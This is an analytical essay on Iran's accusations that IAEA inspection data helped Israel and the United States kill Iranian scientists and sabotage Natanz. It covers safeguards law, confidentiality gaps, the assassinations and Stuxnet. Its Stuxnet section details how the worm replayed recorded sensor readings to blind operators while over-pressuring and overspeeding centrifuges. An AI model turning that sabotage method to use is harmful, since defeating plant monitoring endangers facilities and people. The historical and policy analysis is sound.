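# Iran's charges that nuclear inspection data reached its attackers, and what they mean for inspecting AI

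## What nuclear inspectors learn and who may see it

Since 2010 Iranian officials have said that information gathered by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reached Israel and the United States and helped them kill Iranian scientists and attack Iranian nuclear sites. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, repeated the charge in November 2026, when he accused the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of "relaying information" to Iran's enemies. The IAEA did not immediately reply, according to the Cuban state news agency Prensa Latina in *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

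The Agency is based in Vienna and began work in 1957. It promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that nuclear material stays in civil use. These checks, known as safeguards, consist of accounting, inspection and surveillance of nuclear material. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliges member states without nuclear weapons to accept them. The Director General runs the staff. A Board of Governors from 35 countries receives the staff's reports and votes on whether a state has met its obligations.

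Iran belongs to the treaty and has declared 22 nuclear facilities to the Agency. Enriching uranium means raising its share of the isotope U-235. Iran has enriched uranium to 60%, a level that no other member state without nuclear weapons has produced and stockpiled. Weapons typically use about 90%. Israel attacked several of the declared facilities in June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The two countries began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026.

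Under nuclear safeguards, a state tells the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) where its uranium is and what its plants look like, and inspectors visit to check. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), a handbook for national authorities, acknowledges that such details "if misused could pose a threat to the State's national security".

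### What Iran agreed to disclose

Iran's basic obligations come from its safeguards agreement, which it signed in 1973 and which took effect on 15 May 1974 (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency*, 1974). The agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use anywhere under Iran's control. Iran must keep accounts of that material, report changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month, describe each facility and admit inspectors. On a routine visit, inspectors have access only to the records and to "strategic points" fixed beforehand, where they can measure or watch the material. They give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% and a week's notice at most others, and may make some visits unannounced.

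The agreement also limits how much time inspectors can spend at a site. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1% or more, that is the mass in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant with 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60% has E = 400 × 0.6² = 144, so the formula gives 30 × 12 = 360 days. But the maximum for such a plant can't be set below 450 days, so its limit is 450. The Agency could therefore average more than one inspector a day there all year, and inspectors who spend that much time in a plant learn things about it that they don't record on any form.

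This system dealt mainly with what a state chose to declare. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while its safeguards agreement was in force. An IAEA account of the reform explains that the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997, after the discovery of that programme and later events in North Korea. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the model. A state that applies it must describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. It must also say where it does nuclear fuel research, even research that involves no nuclear material, and set out its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors may ask for access to any place on a site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already visiting the site. They may also ask to take environmental samples at places they name elsewhere in the country.

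Iran has never ratified its Protocol. It applied the terms voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006. It applied them again, provisionally, from 16 January 2016 (IAEA, 2025) until February 2021.

Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical annex to the safeguards agreement, sets out when a state must reveal a new plant. The original version asked for design information normally no later than 180 days before the plant first received nuclear material, by which time construction might be nearly finished. In 1992 the Board set an earlier deadline. Under modified Code 3.1, a state reports a new facility as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever comes earlier, and adds detail as the design develops.

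Iran also stopped applying the modified code in February 2021. The Agency regards the code as binding, and the text of the agreement supports that view, since Article 39 provides for changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements by agreement between Iran and the Agency. The Agency's concern is that late notice leaves time to finish a plant in secret. For Iran, though, early notice puts the location of an unfinished plant in a foreign file years before the plant operates, which a state that expects to be bombed would dislike.

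### What the Agency collects

Material accounts are the core of the system. Iran reports the quantity and composition of each batch of uranium, and the inspectors check the figures against their own measurements. An attack planner with current accounts would know how much uranium each plant held and at what enrichment. But the accounts go out of date quickly. The Agency's last estimate of the Iranian stockpile is for 13 June 2025, the day the Israeli attacks began, and the Agency has not known where the material is since then.

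Design information stays accurate much longer, because halls and pipework stay where they are. Iran must state each facility's purpose, capacity and location, and describe the general layout of its important equipment and the path nuclear material takes through the facility. This information comes closest, of everything in the Agency's files, to what a planner of air strikes would want.

Cameras and seals cover the hours when no inspector is present. The safeguards agreement lets the Agency install its own surveillance equipment where the Subsidiary Arrangements provide for it. The Additional Protocol also requires the state to permit and protect transmission of the data to Vienna, including automatic transmission. The cameras are meant to show whether anyone has moved nuclear material, but they can also show who works in the room and when.

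Environmental samples, by contrast, can reveal what a state never reported. Inspectors collect dust from surfaces, and a laboratory checks it for particles of nuclear material. In the guidance, the IAEA warns states that samples from buildings on a site may expose past nuclear work there, and suggests that they volunteer the history in advance. A sample result can therefore identify one building among many as the place where sensitive work went on.

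Names are the most sensitive category and the one the treaties cover least. The safeguards agreement does not oblige Iran to hand over a list of its scientists, let alone their home addresses. Iran must say who is responsible for accounting at each facility, and it names officials as contacts for the inspectors. Under the Protocol, the Agency can also ask who is carrying out activities at a place that seems connected to a nuclear site. Inspectors learn other names from the Iranian officials who may accompany them, the staff who answer their questions and any scientists they interview. This is enough for an outsider to tell that a person matters to the programme, but an assassin would also need to know the person's car, street and daily habits, which safeguards do not require Iran to disclose.

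### How a plant's design reaches Vienna and beyond

A facility's operator describes its design in a questionnaire, which the national authority sends to the Agency. If Iran considers a drawing particularly sensitive, Article 8 of its agreement lets it keep the drawing in Iran and have Agency staff read it there. Such documents normally stay at the facility under an Agency seal.

Inspectors then compare the description with the building. The Agency says its right to do this lasts from before construction until final decommissioning. Its specialists in Vienna use the design to divide the plant into zones whose inputs and outputs they can measure, and to decide where to count material, apply seals and place cameras. The Agency and the state write the results into a Facility Attachment, the document that governs inspection at that plant. By this stage, several sets of documents describe the same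 rooms, and more people have reason to read them.

Next the Director General reports to the Board. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the report on Iran dated 4 June 2026, shows how much of the inspectors' information reaches the Board. It lists the declared facilities by name and town but contains no floor plans. It breaks down the estimated 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium by enrichment level, including 440.9 kg at up to 60%. It also mentions vehicles moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The Agency's staff had seen the vehicles on commercial satellite images, which other people can also buy.

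The report was marked "For official use only". The Director General addressed it to both the Board and the United Nations Security Council, where the United States has a permanent seat. Six days later, on 10 June, the Board lifted the restriction and anyone could read it.

The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) that Esmaeil Baghaei, the spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, had complained that Western media repeatedly obtain Agency reports before their release. Baghaei called the leaks intentional and blamed American and European pressure. Such a leak is a breach of confidence, but if the June 2026 timetable is typical, the document comes out only a few days early, and Washington already has it.

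An older Iranian complaint was about officials who disclose more than the reports contain, which is potentially worse. In its *Communication dated 5 March 2014* (2014), Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA asked the Agency to investigate information that campaign groups and news agencies had credited to "knowledgeable senior officials close to the IAEA". That phrase could equally describe an Agency employee or a diplomat from a member state who had read the papers.

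As of June 2026 the Agency still did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan. It was due to examine the plant's design in June 2025 but cancelled after the attacks began, and has since offered to look at the papers in Tehran instead. Iran told the Agency in February 2026 that attackers had struck the plant. If that is right, they either had a source other than the Agency for the location or hit the plant along with its surroundings.

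### The secrecy rules and their gaps

The treaty's non-nuclear states all base their safeguards agreements on the same template, INFCIRC/153. Its paragraph 5 contains the main secrecy rule, which Article 5 of Iran's agreement follows almost word for word. The Agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. It "shall not publish or communicate to any State, organization or person" what it learns through safeguards.

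The confidentiality rule has exceptions. The Agency may give specific information to the Board, and to staff who need it for their duties, but only as far as its safeguards work requires. The Board may also publish summarised information on nuclear material if the states directly concerned agree.

Iran has long argued that the Agency stretches these exceptions. In a note carried by the state news agency IRNA (2014), the Iranian government said that anything collected during inspections should count as confidential, and objected that a report contained "numerous confidential technical details". The objection has some merit, because a stockpile figure given to the tenth of a kilogram is more than a summary in the ordinary sense, and Article 5 makes publication depend on Iran's consent.

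In reply, the Agency can point to the standard Subsidiary Arrangements, which allow it to publish approximate totals of nuclear material and a list of facilities with their locations. It can also point to the Board's request in November 2025 for reports on the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and on its centrifuges, the machines that enrich it. That request explains why the Board received the figures better than it explains why the public did. Both sides can cite the agreement because it doesn't specify how much detail the Board needs.

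Article VII.F of the Agency's Statute, which Iran cites alongside Article 5, separately forbids staff to disclose confidential information they learn through their work. Under INFCIRC/66, the rulebook for an older type of agreement, a staff member may share such information only with the Director General and with colleagues whom the Director General has authorised to have it. The Additional Protocol calls for a "stringent regime" of protection, which the Board must approve and periodically review, including conditions of employment and procedures for alleged breaches. The Agency says it has a comprehensive system of classification and access controls. Outsiders have little means of checking this, because the briefing that the 2016 guidance refers to is on a website for member states.

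All these rules bind the Agency and its employees. Article 5 places no duty on a government that has read a report as a member of the Board, so that government could give the contents to its air force without breaching the article.

Iran can reject individual inspectors. Under a procedure called designation, the Director General must send Iran each inspector's name, nationality, qualifications and grade before the inspector can work there, and Iran has 30 days to accept or refuse. Iran may also object at any later time, and the agreement does not require it to give a reason. The Agency must then propose someone else. The matter goes to the Board only if repeated refusals impede inspection. The Protocol makes the procedure more favourable to the Agency, because a state that does not respond within three months is treated as having accepted the inspector.

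A government that suspects an inspector of spying can therefore remove that inspector without proving anything. It can also use this power to remove experienced inspectors it finds inconvenient, and the Agency objected on those grounds when Iran withdrew a group of designations in 2023. Refusing an inspector also does not stop information from leaking through stolen files or through governments that read Board reports.

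### Intelligence that governments give the Agency

Governments also give the Agency material from their own intelligence services, such as documents, satellite pictures and reports of suspect workshops. The Agency has no spies, and after Iraq it could not rely on declarations alone. Its staff compare what a state declares with everything else they know about that state, including intelligence from other members.

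When the Agency acts on a tip, it can reveal information to both Iran and the government that supplied the tip, even if every official follows the rules. Suppose a foreign service supplies a paper that points to an undeclared workshop. Under the Protocol, the Agency must ordinarily give the state a chance to explain an inconsistency before requesting access, and it must give its reasons for any request in writing. Iran learns something from the question about what foreign services know. The Agency learns whether the tip was good from Iran's answer or from the sample that inspectors bring back. The Director General then reports the outcome to the Board, and the government that supplied the paper learns from the report whether its source was right.

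Iran sees this as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement, because some of the governments whose information prompts the Agency's questions are hostile to Iran. The Agency considers that information necessary for finding anything hidden. Refusing all of it would have protected Iran's secrets, but it would also have left inspectors as unable to detect hidden work as they were in Iraq.

### Five routes to an attacker

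Iranian officials often speak of the Agency "giving" information to enemies, but they use the word for several different events. Data that inspectors gathered could reach an attacker in five ways.

1. Disclosure by an insider. An inspector, analyst or senior official deliberately passes information to a foreign government. This breaks the Statute and Article 5, and it is what Eslami alleges of Grossi. Proof would look like a confession, a prosecution, an internal finding or a captured message.

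2. Theft or interception. A foreign service breaks into the Agency's computers, copies an inspector's laptop or taps a data link. The Agency is then a victim, perhaps a careless one, and may never know. Technical evidence of a break-in would count, as would Agency papers in the possession of someone who should not have them.

3. Official reporting. Member states receive the information in documents that the Director General sends to the Board or the Security Council. No one needs to steal anything, and the documents themselves show what the governments learned.

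4. Inference from published material. An analyst combines public Agency reports with satellite images, company records and news. This needs no access to the Agency, and the same method is open to journalists and research institutes.

5. Questions and answers. The Agency's inquiry draws out a fact that Iran had not volunteered, or confirms one that a foreign service only suspected. The trace is in the correspondence and in the reports that describe it.

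A remedy for one of these may be useless against another. Better encryption would protect a camera's data link but wouldn't stop an insider with a password. Shorter Board reports would limit what member governments learn, but the Board would then know less when it votes on compliance.

The attacker may also not have needed the Agency's data. Israel and the United States have their own agents, satellites and intercepts, and Iran holds the originals of nearly everything it sends to the Agency. A plant's operator and the national authority both handle its design questionnaire before any foreigner sees it, so when an attacker knows what the questionnaire contained, the leak may have been in Iran.

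Each charge in the history below involves one or more of these routes and is graded as documented, plausible or unsupported. A charge is documented if something other than the accusation, such as a court record, an admission, an official inquiry or the document itself, shows that the information moved by that route. It is plausible if the Agency held the information at the time and the route was open, but no one has shown that the information moved. It is unsupported if it rests on assertion alone or concerns something the Agency did not have. Whether an attacker then used the information needs separate evidence, because a government can receive a report on a plant and still bomb it based on other information.

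## The killings of scientists and the first charges against the Agency, 2007 to 2012

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four Iranians whom officials described as nuclear scientists. They also wounded a fifth man, who later ran Iran's atomic energy organisation. Iran blamed Israeli, American and British intelligence, and began to accuse the Agency of helping the attackers choose their victims.

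### The attacks

- On 12 January 2010 a remote-controlled bomb on a parked motorcycle killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi outside his home as he left for work. He was a professor at the University of Tehran who worked on quantum field theory and particle physics, subjects some distance from reactors or weapons.
- On 29 November 2010 a motorcyclist attached a bomb to the car of Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer at Shahid Beheshti University. It killed him and injured his wife. He specialised in neutron transport, the study of how neutrons move through materials.
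- Almost simultaneously, an attacker on a motorcycle put a bomb on the car of Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a nuclear physicist at the same university. He heard something hit the car, stopped and told his wife to get out. Both survived with injuries.
- On 23 July 2011 gunmen on a motorcycle shot Darioush Rezaeinejad, who was 35, in front of his home. He and his wife had just collected their daughter from kindergarten.
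- On 11 January 2012 a motorcyclist stuck a magnetic bomb to the car of Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan during the morning rush hour. He was 32 and in charge of procurement at the Natanz enrichment plant, according to Shane (2012), in *Adversaries of Iran Said to Be Stepping Up Covert Actions*.

Rezaeinejad's work is in dispute. Early reports described him as a physics professor, but he was a postgraduate student of electrical engineering. *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran* (Kreider and Momtaz, 2011) cites an unconfirmed report in an Israeli intelligence publication that he was working on a nuclear detonator. The Agency had no obvious reason to know about him if he was only a student, and if he did work on detonators, he belonged to the kind of military project that Iran kept away from inspectors.

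Some lists of victims begin earlier, with Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a professor at Shiraz University who died in January 2007. Iranian authorities blamed a gas leak. Stratfor, a private American intelligence company, said that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had killed him. His sister later accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards of killing him.

No government has admitted to the attacks of 2010 to 2012. The United States denied any part in them, and an Israeli minister called Iran's accusations "completely baseless". But in July 2012 the journalists Dan Raviv and Yossi Melman published a book that attributes at least four killings to Mossad, according to The World's *Spies Against Armageddon book says Israel's Mossad killed Iranian nuclear scientists*.

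### The charges and the replies

Iran was rejecting inspectors before any of these attacks. In January 2007 it asked the Agency to withdraw a group of them, 38 according to the Associated Press, as cited by OpEdNews (2007). The Agency said it still had enough inspectors to do its work. Iran objected to two more on 10 June 2010. The Agency replied that it had full confidence in them and stood by its report of 31 May, which suggests that the dispute was about the report. Neither Agency statement mentions concern for scientists' safety.

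On 4 December 2010, five days after Shahriari's death, Iran's intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, made the first charge against the Agency to follow a killing. He said its "so-called inspectors" included "spies from intelligence services", Gulf News reported in *Iran says UN agency sending spies, not inspectors*. He also blamed Mossad, the CIA and Britain's MI6 for the bombings, which Iran saw as part of a sabotage campaign that included the computer worm Stuxnet. A government could place an intelligence officer among the inspectors, but Moslehi identified no inspector and gave no details that anyone could check, so his charge is unsupported.

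President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad went further in the autumn of 2011. He told a conference in Tehran that the Agency "has provided the names of Iranian nuclear scientists to the Zionists", and that this was how Israel had been able to kill them. Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists* took the remark from Iran's Mehr news agency. Ahmadinejad attributed the claim to Iranian investigations, but this charge is also unsupported, and in the reported remarks he did not say who had passed on the names or when.

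In early November 2011, the Agency was about to publish its evidence that Iran had worked on a nuclear weapon. On 3 November, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's envoy to the Agency, wrote to ask it to release nothing until it had finished its inquiries. He did not say in the letter, which appears in the IAEA's *Communication du 9 novembre 2011* (2011), that publication would endanger anyone. The Agency released the report on 8 November, and The Jewish Chronicle noted that much of it had already leaked to Western media.

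Soltanieh then wrote to Director General Yukiya Amano that "the release of the names" had made Iran's scientists targets for assassination, and that disclosing names broke the Agency's rules. He reserved Iran's right to seek damages for any injury to people or property. Kreider and Momtaz reported on 18 November that the Agency had declined to comment on the claim that it had put people at risk.

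Two months later Ahmadi Roshan was killed, and Iran took the accusation to the UN Security Council. Eshagh Al Habib, its deputy ambassador to the UN, said there was a "high suspicion" that the killers had used the Council's sanctions list and the Agency's interviews with Iranian scientists. He added that Ahmadi Roshan had recently met inspectors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info*. The Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* (2012) quotes Agency spokeswoman Gill Tudor's reply the next day: "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him."

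The two statements are hard to reconcile. Inspectors might have met Ahmadi Roshan in a group and never recorded his name, or one side might be wrong. Press accounts of Al Habib's speech give no date or place for the meeting that the Agency could check. The Agency was investigating what Iran bought abroad, so it might have wanted to talk to a purchasing manager, although an inspector who had come to measure uranium would have had little reason to question him. His name could plausibly have leaked through the Agency if the conversation took place, but if it didn't, this charge is unsupported too.

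Iran's written appeals that month were milder than Al Habib's speech. On 17 January Soltanieh wrote to the chairman of the Board of Governors, Gianni Ghisi, asking him to have member states take concrete steps against attacks on scientists. He didn't accuse the Agency of leaking anything in the letter, which is in the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 9 de febrero de 2012* (2012). Trend reported that Soltanieh also asked the Non-Aligned Movement to denounce the killing. According to RFE/RL, Iran's UN ambassador asked the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to condemn it, and Ban did so.

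Inspections continued despite the killings. Agency staff checked the uranium stock at the main Natanz plant between 15 October and 8 November 2011. After Ahmadi Roshan's death, Iran still agreed to receive a senior Agency delegation at the end of January 2012. Abbasi-Davani had proposed such a visit in October 2011. Iran had appointed him head of its atomic energy organisation three months after the attempt on his life, so he had personal reasons to care about leaks when dealing with the Agency. He raised the subject in a 2012 speech.

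Amano later asked for evidence that the Agency had played a part in the killings. In 2015 the semi-official Fars news agency sent him a book it had published, *Fire at Knowledge*. Fars's deputy managing director, Seyed Yasser Jebrayeeli, wrote in a covering letter that lax control and poor classification of data at the Agency had let hostile states obtain the scientists' names and personal information. He was accusing the Agency of carelessness, whereas Ahmadinejad had accused it of handing the names over. In the passages that The Tower quotes, Jebrayeeli cites no leaked document and relies on the book for proof.

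Iran gained a better argument that same summer, just after it agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its nuclear programme and widened inspection in return for sanctions relief. On 17 July the White House press secretary, Josh Earnest, said that years of inspections would make any later American or Israeli decisions about targets better informed. Iran protested in a letter of 24 July, which the IAEA circulated. Earnest was talking about future military strikes, not the dead scientists, and his remark does not show that anyone passed on inspection data. But he had said publicly, for the White House, that inspection would help an attacker, and the Agency's confidentiality rules are meant to prevent that.

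### Who had published the names

The strongest support for Iran's case is the UN sanctions list. Security Council Resolution 1747 of 24 March 2007 named Abbasi-Davani as a senior defence ministry scientist who worked closely with Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. It also listed Fakhrizadeh, the former head of a military research centre. The list was public more than three and a half years before the bomb on Abbasi-Davani's car.

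The list was the Security Council's, however, and the Agency had a smaller part in it. The entry on Fakhrizadeh mentions that the Agency had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. The list also cites Agency reports as having identified two companies in the centrifuge programme. The Agency's work therefore did appear in a public list, and readers could see that inspectors particularly wanted to question Fakhrizadeh.

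None of the four men killed between 2010 and 2012 is on the list. The April 2012 version, the UN Security Council's *Individuals and entities designated as subject to the travel ban* (2012), names 43 people. Six of them worked at Natanz, including the manager of the enrichment facilities and the head of the pilot plant, but none of the six was a victim in this period. The Natanz employee whom the attackers did kill, a purchasing manager, was not on the list, so they must have learned about him some other way.

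The November 2011 report fits Soltanieh's accusation even less well. Ali-Mohammadi, Shahriari and Rezaeinejad were already dead when it appeared, and it does not mention Ahmadi Roshan. Its annex on possible weapons work names one Iranian scientist, Fakhrizadeh, who had been on the sanctions list since 2007. The main text also names Abbasi-Davani, but only as the vice-president Amano had been corresponding with.

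Soltanieh had a stronger point about Fakhrizadeh, whom assassins killed in 2020. The report named him and said, citing a member state, that in February 2011 he had moved his office from Malek Ashtar University of Technology in Tehran to a neighbouring site. That state already had the information, but publication gave it to every other reader. It is arguable whether this broke the Agency's rules, because the confidentiality article in Iran's agreement covers what the Agency learns through safeguards, and this information came from a foreign government.

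Much of the intelligence in the report also came to the Agency from governments. More than ten member states had provided material that included purchasing records and details of foreign trips by people said to be involved in weapons work. One state had reported that an Iranian official sought help from Shahid Beheshti University in 2005 with calculations about a sphere of uranium compressed by explosives. Shahriari and Abbasi-Davani both taught there. The report does not connect either man to the request, but at least one government had its own source on the university. Foreign services that tracked Iran's purchases could also have come across Ahmadi Roshan without help from inspectors, because he handled purchasing for Natanz.

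The scientists' own publications were another source of names. The Agency had searched the scientific literature and found papers on neutron transport by groups at Shahid Beheshti University and Amir Kabir University. It had also found that two Iranian researchers presented work on fast detonators at a conference in Iran in 2005 and then at an international one. The Agency did not name the researchers, but a library search would supply their names. Shahriari worked on neutron transport, and an outsider could have identified him from his university post and published work alone. A literature search would not have identified someone who did not publish, such as a purchasing manager.

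Agency interviews could have revealed names as well. After October 2003, Iran made people available to inspectors as part of a promise of full disclosure. The November 2011 report does not identify the people inspectors met, and the Iranian officials quoted here named only one victim, Ahmadi Roshan, as having been interviewed.

An exchange in 2008 is better documented. The Agency showed Iran papers from a member state that described alleged weapons studies. Iran's 117-page answer dismissed the allegations as based on forged documents, but it acknowledged some of the names of people, places and organisations. The Agency reported this to the Board, so the state that had supplied the papers could learn that some of the names were real. This is the question-and-answer route described earlier. The Agency's account does not list the names Iran confirmed or link them to the four men who died.

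Fakhrizadeh reportedly thought that Iran was telling the Agency too much. According to IranWire, the book *The Sealed Secret* recounts his displeasure with Iran's own negotiators over "the delivery of all kinds of information from every government agency" to the inspectors. If the account is right, the Agency had more information about Iranian institutions than the published reports show, and some of the people in charge of secret work worried about this before the killings began.

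### How the attackers found their victims

All of these attacks required more information than the victim's name and employer. Ali-Mohammadi's killers knew where he lived and were ready when he left home. The bombers of 29 November 2010 found two moving cars in morning traffic at almost the same moment. Rezaeinejad's killers caught him outside his home on his way back from the kindergarten. Someone had to follow these men or learn their routines from a person who knew them.

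The UN's sanctions list gives no home address for any of the 43 people on it, so it would not have helped the attackers learn the victims' daily movements. The version that the UN Security Council (2025) restored in September 2025 has a field for addresses, and Abbasi-Davani's is marked "na". An inspector might notice a car or overhear a remark about someone's commute, but Iran has produced no evidence that any inspector learned such details and passed them on. The charge that the Agency supplied the victims' daily movements is unsupported in all five cases.

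Iran's account of how the killers worked comes largely from confessions. Majid Jamali Fashi, whom Iran executed in May 2012, said on state television in January 2011 that Mossad had trained him near Tel Aviv to kill Ali-Mohammadi. He said that on the morning of the attack he called to check that the plan had not changed, then parked the motorcycle near a tree. Western intelligence officials told *Time* magazine that the confession was genuine, which gives it more weight than most statements made in custody. The confession describes a planned ambush with local help, but it doesn't explain how Mossad first picked out Ali-Mohammadi.

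The next set of confessions proved unreliable. In August 2012 state television showed a programme called *Terror Club*, in which 12 people confessed to involvement in the killings. They had been in custody since June without contact with the outside world, according to Amnesty International's *Iran TV “Confessions” Breach Suspects’ Rights* (2012). Human Rights Watch reviewed the programme and found that the authorities offered no evidence except the confessions. Amnesty International also recorded that Moslehi, the minister who had accused the inspectors of spying, had announced that everyone involved in the assassinations was under arrest.

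One of the 12 was Mazyar Ebrahimi, who dealt in broadcasting equipment. He told IranWire that interrogators beat him with a cable until he could not walk, carried him to a chair in front of the camera and made him repeat what they told him. The Tehran prosecutor announced indictments against 18 people in March 2013, but the trial never took place and Iran had released all the accused by August 2014. In 2019 a government spokesman, Ali Rabiei, said that some people in the case had confessed truthfully, but he did not say which ones. He said others had not gone through a proper counter-espionage process and had received compensation, as Iran International reported in *Iran's government confirms torture and forced confession claims*.

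A case built this way can't show how the attackers found the scientists, and it also weakens the charge against the Agency. Ahmadinejad had relied on unnamed Iranian investigations, and the intelligence ministry's best-known investigation of the killings rested on statements from people the state later freed. The ministry may still have caught some real agents. Raviv said that Mossad officials were shocked when people who worked for them appeared on Iranian television.

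Foreign reporting covers who ordered the killings in more detail than how the victims were tracked. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* quoted an Israeli intelligence source who called Rezaeinejad's shooting the first public operation of Mossad's new chief, Tamir Pardo. A former senior American intelligence official told Kreider and Momtaz that people usually assumed Israel was responsible, but that the Israelis would "just smile" when asked. The most concrete clue to the tracking is in the unconfirmed Israeli report about Rezaeinejad and the detonator. It also said that he was seen every day at a nuclear laboratory in northern Tehran, which would mean that someone was watching the laboratory.

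## Stuxnet, cut power lines and breaches of the Agency's own secrecy, 2004 to 2012

While the killings went on, saboteurs were also attacking the Natanz plant where Ahmadi Roshan worked. Their best-known weapon was the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. The Agency published counts of the plant's centrifuges throughout the attack. Anyone could have used those counts to judge how well the worm was working, but building it took a different kind of information.

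### How Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas inside a tall rotor. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges followed an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen, and they broke often. Iran piped them together in groups of 164, called cascades. Each cascade had 15 stages, and the gas became more enriched with each stage towards one end.

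To keep a cascade running when machines failed, Iran fitted every centrifuge with valves that cut it off from the pipes if it began to vibrate. But cutting off several machines in one stage raised the gas pressure in the others, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to let out the excess. The early version of Stuxnet turned this protection system against the centrifuges. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, worked out the sequence from the code and from pictures of the plant:

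1. The worm infected the Siemens S7-417 controllers, the industrial computers that operated the valves. One controller handled up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.
2. It waited for a particular combination of conditions in the plant. Then it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.
3. It shut off all the centrifuges in the first two and last two stages. Gas kept flowing into the cascade but could no longer leave it.
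4. It kept the exhaust valves closed, probably by altering the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure looked normal.
5. The pressure rose and strained the rotors. The worm stopped before the gas turned solid, which would have wrecked hundreds of machines at once and told Iran's engineers that something other than bad luck was responsible.

Someone submitted a copy of this version to an antivirus website in 2007, but nobody recognised it for years. It was apparently active at Natanz by the end of 2007, and it targeted six of the 18 cascades in a module, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013).

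In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method: changing the speed of the rotors. Each centrifuge motor drew its current from a frequency converter, a power supply that sets how fast the motor turns. A smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315, managed the converters of one cascade. The worm took over this controller and used it to make the motors speed up.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, describe how the worm changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. The normal speed in the code was 1,064 hertz, or turns per second. For 15 minutes the worm pushed the rotors towards 1,410 hertz. At that speed the rotor wall moves at 443 metres per second, and its aluminium fails at about 440 to 450. After 27 days, the worm slowed the rotors towards 2 hertz over 50 minutes and then returned them to normal speed. It repeated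 the sequence after another 27 days.

The rotors may never have reached 1,410 hertz. The converters raised the frequency by 0.3525 hertz per second, or about 317 hertz in 15 minutes, so a rotor that started at 1,064 hertz would have reached about 1,381. This could still have broken it, because a rotor vibrates hard as it passes through certain speeds.

### Where the makers could have learned about the plant

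The code contains several facts about Natanz, and the Agency knew only some of them.

The Agency apparently did not know exactly which controllers Iran used. It had established that Iran obtained Siemens controllers of this general type in 2002 or 2003 and had probably diverted them to the nuclear programme. But an official close to the Agency told Albright and colleagues that Iran never let inspectors look at the control equipment closely enough to identify the model. Langner also writes that Iran kept these details from inspectors.

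The frequency converters are even stronger evidence against a leak from the Agency. Before attacking, the worm checked for at least 33 converters of two makes, one Finnish and one Iranian. Iran had not declared the make or source of its converters, and officials close to the Agency said the inspectors did not know which ones the plant used. These officials spoke anonymously and had an interest in clearing the Agency, but if they were right, whoever wrote the code learned the makes from another source.

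The Agency did know the operating speed. A senior official close to the Agency gave the IR-1's normal speed as 1,065 hertz. In mid-2008, an official from a government that followed Iran's programme had told Albright's institute that it was 1,064, the figure in Stuxnet's code. Khan's 2004 confession gave 63,000 turns a minute, or 1,050 hertz. So at least one government had the number and did not need to steal it from the Agency. Another official close to the Agency said that Iran often ran its machines at only 1,007 hertz to reduce breakages, but the code does not use that figure.

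Inspectors could also see how Iran grouped its centrifuges. Agency reports counted the cascades, and anyone who walked through the hall could study the piping. But Khan had supplied the layout of 164 machines in four rows, so the attackers could have got it from his customers or his papers. Iran itself carelessly revealed the rest in television broadcasts, which showed control-room screens from which Langner could read the stages, valves and pressure sensors. The press photographs Langner used from President Ahmadinejad's tour date from 2008, too late to have helped the attackers build the version submitted to the antivirus site in 2007.

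Iran seems to have designed the exhaust valves itself between 2003 and 2006, so Khan's papers would not have covered them. Langner thinks the worm's makers must have had an excellent source on the plant. He also thinks they tested the worm on a working cascade filled with uranium gas, which only a government could have done.

It is therefore plausible that Stuxnet's makers learned the speed and the layout from an Agency leak, though they had other ways to learn both. The evidence does not support a leak of the controller models or the converters, since the Agency apparently did not have that information.

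Journalists later described a human source. In 2019 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that an agent of the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, had got into Natanz in 2007 and released the worm there (NL Times, *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program*, 2019). The paper's journalists believed at the time that the agent was an Iranian mechanic who worked for a front company (Iran International, *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*).

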